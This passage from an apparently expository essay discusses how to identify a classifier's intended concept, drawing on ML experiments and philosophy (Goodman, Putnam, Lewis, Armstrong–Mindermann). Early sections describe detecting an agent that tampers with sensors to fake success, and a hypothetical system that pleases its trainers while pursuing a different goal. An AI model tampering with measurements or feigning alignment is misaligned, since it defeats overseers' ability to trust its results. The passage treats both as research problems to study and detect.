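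In these data, the agent never tampers when the outcome is good. The real outcome and the readings can therefore disagree in only one way, when the outcome is bad and the readings are good. Daniels and colleagues dropped the other pattern of disagreement from ACE's loss. The head trained to output "bad" in cases of disagreement is then meant to track the real outcome. This would not work on HappyFaces, because smiling faces with SAD and unsmiling faces with HAPPY both occur.

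The experiments used two datasets, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, and two small language models. About 10% of the untrusted cases were fake successes, and ACE assumed a mix rate of at least 0.1. Each method was scored by its AUC for telling real successes from fake ones. The best method, which trains a classifier to look for evidence of tampering, scored 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within 0.01 of the best method on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories, it fell short of the best method but clearly beat the baselines. DivDis also beat the baselines but did worse than ACE, especially on Generated Stories.

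Unlike the best method, ACE did not use the separate readings of the individual sensors or any sensor readings from the untrusted data. Daniels and colleagues suggest that this could be useful against an agent skilled enough never to leave traces of a failed attempt. However, the approach depends on the one-sided pattern, which would no longer hold if a sensor could break while the diamond was safe, because good outcomes would then also occur with bad readings.

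The experiment measured detection on a held-out test set, and no agent trained against the detector. If one did, an AUC of 0.985 could be less reassuring. A real success would outrank all 100 fakes in a set only 22% of the time, assuming each comparison were independent.

### Does a model that knows human values make them easier to specify?

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and their critics disagree about a similar question for far more general goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works at MIRI, wrote a fable about a person who wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and a device grants the wish by throwing her out. The person also wanted her alive and unhurt, but didn't include that in the wish. Yudkowsky's point was that human values contain a great many such details.

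Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models now supply much of this detail. He distinguishes producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would from making an AI system maximise that function. In his reading, MIRI's researchers expected both to be hard. He cites a 2016 paper by Nate Soares, which said that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". GPT-4, the leading model when Barnett was writing, already gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a model that accepts images whether an outcome was good, and use its answers as an adequate value function.

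Barnett's argument depends on GPT-4's answers being available to anyone who asks. An AI system might understand people perfectly and still lie or stay silent, and people could not then use its understanding as a specification. A function that people can query and test is real progress on the first task, even if the second remains unsolved. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI expected advanced AI to misunderstand them.

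Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligent system to predict human judgments well. In his view, the hard part is getting a concept into a system's preferences rather than into its model of the world. The complexity of human values matters because it makes the target for those preferences small. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. They might be part of the machine if anyone could build it, but they don't bring anyone much closer to building it.

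One argument for this position is that the world corrects false beliefs more reliably than unwanted goals. A system with false beliefs about people will make bad predictions in many areas. But a system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which has worked out that pleasing its trainers will help, can do as well in training as one that shares its trainers' goals. Both goals fit the training data, so the data underspecifies the goal in the same way that it can underspecify a classifier. Critics answer that training penalises bad behaviour as well as bad predictions, and that the corrections become more detailed as a system improves. This is true of situations that occur in training, and the disagreement is mostly about situations that don't.

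Another reply is that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. Suppose that each extra bit in a goal's description halves the probability that training produces that goal. If the intended goal takes 1,000 bits and a rival takes 990, the odds favour the rival by $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. A system that understands people much better might need only 20 bits for the intended goal and 10 for the rival, but the odds would be the same because the gap is still 10 bits. Evidence that language models shorten the description of the intended goal by more than that of its rivals would support Barnett's argument.

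How serious these objections are depends on how the system uses the function. A program that scores possible plans with a separate reward function and carries out the best one will pursue whatever that function measures. A good specification therefore removes much of the risk, and the main danger is that the top-ranked plan is one of the rare plans the function scores wrongly. Training a neural network with the same rewards only strengthens behaviour that scored well, so the network may end up with some other goal that led to the same behaviour. This is the case that concerns Yudkowsky.

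Barnett considers the objection that a human-level judge isn't good enough. He calls a higher standard unreasonable and inconsistent with MIRI's earlier essays, which were about judgments ordinary people already make. This is persuasive as a reading of the fable, since any ordinary person would object to throwing the mother out of the building, but less persuasive as an answer to the problem of search. People also make rare mistakes, and a system that searched 100,000 plans for one a human judge would wrongly approve might well find it. Barnett notes that early discussions treated such extreme solutions as a separate difficulty, called "edge instantiation".

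A year later, Barnett kept his view but said he had worded the post carelessly. He restated its main idea as a claim about behaviour, that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended instead of following them literally to an extreme. One reviewer of the post agreed that opinion had shifted. The reviewer wrote that in 2007 people in these discussions thought it was impossible to safely extract approximate human values into a convenient form, and that by 2023 language models had done it. Another reviewer considered the question extremely important but thought the discussion had failed to make progress.

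A later exchange shows why it is hard to settle the matter by asking a model. In an old thought experiment of Yudkowsky's, an AI that has learned to value smiles fills the world with tiny molecular smiley faces. A critic asked a language model about such faces, and it did not mistake them for what people want. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that a system aiming only for high ratings from people would give the same answer. The answer is consistent with either goal, just as a smiling face with HAPPY across it fits both heads. Better evidence would come from cases where people would give a high rating to something they did not want.

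## Does a pretrained selector solve the identification problem or move it?

A selector is itself the product of training on examples. If a classifier's training labels can leave the intended concept open, the selector's training data might leave it open too. The charge that a selector only moves the problem has four premises:

1. The task's labels do not determine the intended concept.
2. A description picks out a concept only if something interprets it.
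3. A pretrained selector learned to interpret descriptions from finite data.
4. Those data also fail to separate some concepts.

The conclusion of this *relocation argument* is that the identification problem recurs inside the selector.

The premise about labels is true whenever a spurious correlation is complete, but it is false, or nearly so, for the original Waterbirds data, which include some birds on mismatched backgrounds. The argument therefore applies only to tasks that need a selector.

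The exact conclusion is weaker than it looks. Let $U(D)$ be the set of concept pairs that the data $D$ leave unseparated, which means that both concepts give the same answer on every example in $D$. If $P$ is the pretraining data, a pair stays unseparated by the two collections together only if neither collection separates it:

$$U(D\cup P)=U(D)\cap U(P).$$

The premises imply that $U(P)$ contains some pair of concepts, but not necessarily the pair a particular user cares about, such as the smile and the printed word. Every collection of data leaves some pair unseparated, but the pair may differ from one collection to another. To show that the problem recurs for HappyFaces, a critic would have to show that $U(P)$ contains the pair of the smile and the printed word.

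### Grue and the limits of finite data

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a colour word, *grue*, that shows why no finite data can separate all concepts. Something is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two concepts imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date, but we can't distinguish them using emeralds examined before it. In classifier terms, this is a complete spurious correlation with a mix rate of zero.

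For any concept, we can construct a rival that matches it on all the pretraining data by choosing an input outside the data and reversing the concept's label there. The premise that pretraining data leave some concepts unseparated is therefore certainly true, even for CLIP's 400 million images. But no user is likely to want, and no head is likely to learn, a rival like "smiling in photographs taken before 2040, and the printed word after that". The premise matters in practice only if somebody could plausibly mean each of the unseparated concepts.

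Goodman wanted a rule that accepts "green" and rejects "grue". *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) describes his view that Hume's question of how to justify induction had no answer and needed none. We justify a deduction by showing that it follows the general rules of deduction, and Goodman looked for comparable rules for induction. He proposed *entrenchment*, by which we should prefer "green" because people have used it far more often than "grue" to extend past observations to new cases.

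A model's preference for familiar concepts resembles entrenchment. Captions often mention smiling but never the rival concept that changes in 2040, so a selector trained on them strongly favors smiling. On HappyFaces, however, both concepts are entrenched. People have long described smiles and read words, so past usage can't determine which concept a new user wants.

Philosophers have also accused Goodman of moving the problem rather than solving it. *Formalism, Foundations, and Forecast* concludes that sorting predictions by entrenchment is arbitrary and "only postpones the underlying problem". Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that facts about which words are entrenched are no more accessible than facts about which classes matter in nature. Every past use of "green" also fits the hypothesis that speakers meant grue, so counting those uses as evidence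 for green assumes the answer. Captions have a more ordinary version of this problem, since the past use of "duck" in captions fits the lake almost as well as the bird.

### Can more words settle what words mean?

A user who worries that the selector has misunderstood "happy" can add a sentence of explanation. Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, gave an argument that suggests this can never be enough. His target was the view that even an ideal theory, one that fits every observation and is as simple and plausible as anyone could wish, might still be false. The argument goes as follows:

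1. Take an ideal theory. It is consistent, and both the theory and the world contain infinitely many things.
2. By a theorem of logic, there is a *model* of the theory, a structure in which all its sentences are true, with exactly as many things in it as the world has.
3. Match the things in the model one-to-one with things in the world, and carry the model's relations over.
4. The theory's words now refer to things in the world, and all its sentences are true.

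Since this works for almost any world, Putnam asked what could make the resulting interpretation wrong. Suppose that Ann is smiling and Bob is not, and that the theory is "exactly one of them is smiling". The theory stays true if "smiling" applies to Bob alone. If we add "Ann is smiling" to rule this out, "Ann" could refer to Bob. If we add that smiling causes the corners of the mouth to rise, "causes" and "rise" could be reinterpreted too. Putnam says that how "causes" can refer is as much of a puzzle as how "cat" can. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *the incoherence of metaphysical realism* notes that causality, which had seemed to tie language to reality, becomes one more relation open to interpretation.

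Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, argues that Putnam's treatment of every such addition as "just more theory" rests on a confusion. If words refer through causal chains, a correct interpretation has to respect those chains, which is different from making the sentence "words refer through causal chains" come out true. A constraint can apply even if no one states it, so there need not be a statement to interpret.

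CLIP treats the prompt "ignore any writing" as text to match against an image, rather than as an instruction. *Dyslexify* switches off the attention heads that carry information about writing, which makes CLIP conform to the same constraint without having to understand it. Somebody still has to decide that writing should be suppressed, but carrying out that decision no longer depends on how CLIP interprets a sentence.

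Putnam's argument also concerns a more radical uncertainty than the one a selector raises. CLIP's calculation is fixed, so the descriptions, pictures and heads determine which head it selects. The uncertainty is whether that head matches what the user meant. A description does need interpretation, but this doesn't lead to an endless series of interpretations, because the series ends with CLIP's calculation, which a person can test on examples.

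A sceptic could ask how we know that the words describing the test have the right meaning. Lewis observes that the rules of debate favour the sceptic, who can question the words in any answer. The answer may still be right, even though the person giving it can't win the debate.

### Natural properties

To explain what does fix the meaning of words, Lewis proposes, crediting G. H. Merrill, that some things are more eligible to be meant than others. Most classes are arbitrary collections, and only a few follow real similarities in nature. Eligibility is a matter of degree. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, which form a more natural class than green things, and grue things are less natural still. The correct interpretation of a language best balances choosing natural referents with making what people say come out true.

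Lewis places properties of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, at the top of the scale. Cats and pencils rank far lower, but the chain of definitions connecting them to physics is still much shorter than the chain for an arbitrary class.

Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), also shows why simplicity can't replace naturalness. For any complicated theory $S$, we can invent a predicate $F$ that applies to everything in worlds where $S$ is true and to nothing elsewhere. $S$ then reduces to one short axiom, $\forall x\,Fx$. Choosing the simplest theory is therefore useless unless the vocabulary is limited, and Lewis limits it to words for natural properties. The same trick makes "grue" as simple as "green" in a language that has "grue" as a primitive word.

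Lewis applies naturalness to intentions using a puzzle from Saul Kripke. *Quaddition* gives the same results as addition for small numbers, but gives 5 once a number exceeds some limit. A person who has only added small numbers has done nothing that rules out quaddition. Lewis answers that the person intends addition by default because it is more natural. To intend quaddition, they would have to say or think something that overrides that default.

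This answers grue-like rivals well, but it hardly helps choose between two heads. Smiles and printed words are both familiar, reasonably natural features, and Lewis doesn't claim that naturalness settles close cases. In W. V. O. Quine's example, a foreign word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and Lewis says the alternatives to rabbits seem only slightly less eligible, if at all. He accepts that moderate uncertainty about reference will remain.

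Naturalness could even favour the shortcut. The class "waterbird" groups species by where they live, whereas water is a single substance and probably more natural on Lewis's scale. The bird is the better interpretation because the user chose the word "waterbird", and that choice has to outweigh any advantage water has in naturalness. People who want an unusual distinction therefore have to say more, and the language models that Si and colleagues tested were least responsive to instructions about unusual features.

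Philosophers also disagree about whether the proposal works on its own terms. Williams (2005) argues that it follows from three independently motivated ideas, and so isn't an ad hoc response to Putnam, but that it has severe limitations. In *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen points out that anyone who uses it must accept that classes are real and that nature divides them into natural and arbitrary ones.

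### What people want and how they make mistakes

We could instead start with what the user thinks and work out the meaning of the words from that. Lewis considered this a better starting point but expected it to "relocate, rather than avoid, the problem". His argument in *New Work* uses possible worlds that are alike in everything a person observes and does. An interpreter can swap the probabilities and values they attribute to the person for two such worlds, and the new interpretation will predict the same behaviour. Behaviour therefore can't rule out that the person secretly values something horrible that never shows in what they do.

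Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a related result about inferring goals from behaviour. They describe a person using a reward function $R$, which says what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's *policy* $\pi$, meaning what they do in every situation, is then

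$$p(R)=\pi.$$

Even if an observer knows a person's policy $\pi$ perfectly, every possible reward function can be paired with a planner that produces $\pi$, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output $\pi$. The person might want nothing and act as they do anyway. They might want exactly what they do, so that every apparent mistake is a success. Or they might hate everything they do and choose the worst action each time.

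The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which here means preferring the pair $(p,R)$ with the shortest description as a computer program. Armstrong and Mindermann show that these three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. A program containing a correct pair can compute $\pi$ by applying $p$ to $R$, and a few more lines turn $\pi$ into an absurd pair. If the simplest correct pair takes $K_{\min}$ bits, each absurd pair takes at most $K_{\min}+c$ bits, where $c$ is small in a reasonable programming language.

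Reversing the sign is just as cheap. Define the planner $-p$ by $-p(R)=p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi,$$

so a person who wants $R$ and pursues it competently has a counterpart who wants the opposite and pursues it perversely, with the same behaviour and nearly the same complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair most people would consider reasonable is *more* complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include details such as how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what people pay for chocolate compared with wine. They state this as a conjecture and support it with evidence about human judgment, not with a proof.

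A similar ambiguity affects human labels. Suppose a person labels an unsmiling face with HAPPY across it "sad". The person may want expressions and label them accurately, or want words and get every conflict wrong. Earlier, one such label multiplied the odds for the smile detector by 19, because the calculation assumed that people mislabel 5% of conflicts. If error rates of 5% and 95% were equally likely, the factor would be

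$$\frac{\tfrac12(0.95)+\tfrac12(0.05)}{\tfrac12(0.05)+\tfrac12(0.95)}=1.$$

A hundred labels that all follow the expression would also leave the odds unchanged, since they fit someone who wants expressions and labels accurately exactly as well as someone who wants words and deliberately labels wrongly. Labels are informative because we assume that people usually label correctly. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, but it doesn't come from the labels. A critic who rejects selectors because they rest on an outside assumption would have to reject human labels for the same reason.

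The theorem applies only partly to classifiers. It doesn't show that a smile detector and a word reader are equally simple, and for a given network they probably aren't. We can therefore still choose between them by simplicity, though the simpler one may not be the one the user wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people regularly judge what others want and when they have made mistakes, and that these judgments often agree. They conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* (beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational) that observation alone can't supply. The text used to train language models is full of such judgments ("she meant to press the other button"), so a model can learn to predict them. Whoever uses the model as a selector must still assume that those predictions are correct, but this is much more plausible than a bare preference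 for short programs.

### When moving the problem is progress

The best reply to the relocation argument is that the problem may be easier in its new place. A small example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Nelson Goodman* shows how little it can take. Rudolf Carnap had proposed a way to reconstruct colours from nothing but a record of which items share some colour. Take six striped bars:

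| Bar | Colours, original set | Colours, changed set |
|---|---|---|
| A | green, black | green, black |
| B | black | black |
| C | black, red | black, red |
| D | red | red |
| E | green | green, black |
| F | green, black, red | green, black, red |

Carnap's method forms the largest possible groups in which every bar shares a colour with every other. In the original set, the groups are {A, B, C, F} (black), {A, E, F} (green) and {C, D, F} (red), so the method recovers all three colours. In the changed set, green never appears without black, so the groups are {A, B, C, E, F} and {C, D, F}, and the method cannot find green. Goodman called this the "constant companionship difficulty". It is the same problem as a complete spurious correlation. The original set avoided it only because bar E was green but not black.

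Pretraining data can supply bars like E. Take the user who wants to detect collapsed lungs and whose training labels always match the presence of a chest drain. Suppose a selector learned from 1,000 captioned X-rays:

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Caption mentions a collapsed lung | 400 | 200 |
| Caption doesn't mention one | 100 | 300 |

A rule based on the lung fits all 1,000 captions, while a rule based on drains fits only 700. The 300 exceptions are 200 patients who have not yet been treated and 100 who have a drain because of heart surgery. Because these data separate the two concepts, moving the problem to the selector is progress.

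Now suppose the selector learned from 100,000 captioned X-rays, all from hospitals that insert a drain before every scan of a collapsed lung and never use drains for anything else. Both rules fit every caption. Although this collection is a hundred times as large, it doesn't help the selector choose between the rules because it contains the same correlation as the task's data, so the relocation argument is right about this selector.

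Real pretraining data usually fall between these cases, and breaking the correlation in a few examples may not be enough. Suppose that collapsed and healthy lungs are equally common, and that 90% of collapsed lungs and 10% of healthy ones have a drain. The lung's appearance points to the right answer 80% of the time, independently of the drain. For an untreated patient whose lung looks collapsed, the odds of a collapse are

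$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9}=\frac49,$$

or a probability of 31%. An ideal learner would therefore call this lung healthy. It would be right on 90% of all X-rays and wrong on every conflict between lung and drain. If the lung's appearance were 95% reliable, the odds would be 19 to 9 in favour of a collapse, and the same learner would be right on 95% of the conflicts. The selector thus needs evidence for the intended feature that outweighs the correlation, as well as examples in which the correlation fails. This may be why the smallest version of CLIP still relied mostly on the background in Waterbirds, although web photographs must include many ducks on grass.

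Moving the identification problem to the selector can also help when the selector makes many mistakes, provided they are unrelated to the wrong head's mistakes. However, the errors of different models often overlap.

The new assumption, that the selector is right on more than half of the conflicts, may also be easier to test, because a user can check it with a few dozen labelled conflicts. Testing the selector saves labels only if the user has many tasks. Labelling 16 conflicts in each of 200 tasks takes 3,200 labels, while checking the selector on 20 of those tasks takes 320. The user then has to assume that the selector shares a shortcut with a head about as often in the other 180 tasks as in those 20. This is a further inductive step, but a modest one, and choosing the 20 tasks at random reduces the risk.

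### Convergence between models

Lewis's reply would be more useful if there were evidence about which concepts are natural. Agreement between independently trained models might provide some. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that a small summary of a system's details usually contains the information that matters far away from the system, and that a wide range of minds will learn roughly the same summaries. He calls this the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough for most purposes. If the hypothesis is true of everyday concepts, a pretrained model probably already has them.

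*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the related claim that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its evidence includes a test of whether pictures that an image model places close together have captions that a language model also places close together. More capable language models matched image models better, but the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. The paper leaves open whether that is a lot or a little.

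Later results are mixed. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated text embeddings from one model's space into another's without any matched pairs of texts, which would be impossible if the two spaces had unrelated structures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that larger networks score higher on common measures of similarity for purely statistical reasons. After correcting for this, it found that most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though models still tended to place the same items close together.

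Even strong agreement between models could arise because many of them are trained on overlapping collections of web pages, with the same captions. A better test would train two models on collections with different accidental correlations and compare their answers. For example, ducks could appear mostly on lakes in one collection and mostly in farmyards in the other, and both models could be tested on ducks in unusual places. Agreement on those images would be hard to attribute to shared data.

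Ducks really do live near water, so a model that learns the statistics of reality will learn that association too. In Huh and colleagues' mathematical account, similarity in the ideal representation follows pointwise mutual information, a measure of co-occurrence. Peng and colleagues use the same measure to explain CLIP's reliance on backgrounds. If good models converge on reality, they would therefore all learn the same shortcut. The finding that more capable language models make more similar mistakes fits this possibility, though it doesn't establish the cause.

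Lewis would also object to defining naturalness as convergence between models. He rejects the view that properties become natural because thinkers think about them. On his account, there is no fact about what anyone is thinking unless some properties are already natural. Convergence could at most be evidence that a concept is natural, and only if other explanations for the convergence were less likely.

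Putnam's work gives a reason to doubt that making the same predictions requires having the same concepts. One geometer can treat a line as made of points, while another treats "points" as shorthand for sets of ever-shorter line segments, and they will agree about every measurement. Similarly, two models could give the same answers for all familiar pictures while using different concepts, and they might then disagree about a new kind of picture.

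Models may also converge on concepts that differ from human ones, which could explain some of the hard-to-convey concepts in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. Even if convergence were complete, a model that had learned both "smile" and "printed word" exactly as people understand them would still need information about which one the HappyFaces user wants.

### Concept alignment

Research on *concept alignment* asks how people and models could come to share concepts. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue that sharing concepts has to come before any attempt to give AI systems human values. Young children who see juice poured from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one often believe there is now more juice. An adult and a child who both want to share the juice fairly may still disagree about what is fair, because the child doesn't yet have the concept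 of volume. Rane and colleagues use the example of an image classifier that learned to associate "wolf" with the snow behind the animal, so the model and its users share a word but not a concept.

Rane and colleagues consider several ways to detect such differences. Researchers can compare the geometry of two systems' representations, for example by checking whether "man" is related to "king" as "woman" is to "queen". They warn that a match doesn't guarantee that the model uses the concept as a person would. They also expect training on several kinds of input to help, since a system that has seen apples has a sensory basis for the word "apple". They mention CLIP as a first step. The Waterbirds results suggest that such training has limits, since photographs can tie a word to the background as well as to the object.

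Rane and colleagues' other proposal is interaction. People rarely share a concept exactly from the start, but they notice and correct misunderstandings as they talk, and the researchers think AI systems need to be able to do the same. Their goal is for people and AI systems to communicate as well as people do with each other, but they want stronger proof of understanding from a model than from a person, because people can rely on having similar bodies and experiences.

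Active querying is a very limited form of such a conversation, in which a person's answer about one picture rules out one of two plausible meanings. Rane and colleagues also discuss Quine's example, in which a linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit in the grass. Pointing can't distinguish the rabbit from its undetached parts, because anyone who points at one also points at the other. But if the linguist suspects that "gavagai" means the grass, pointing at a patch of grass with no rabbit and asking whether that is "gavagai" will probably settle the question.
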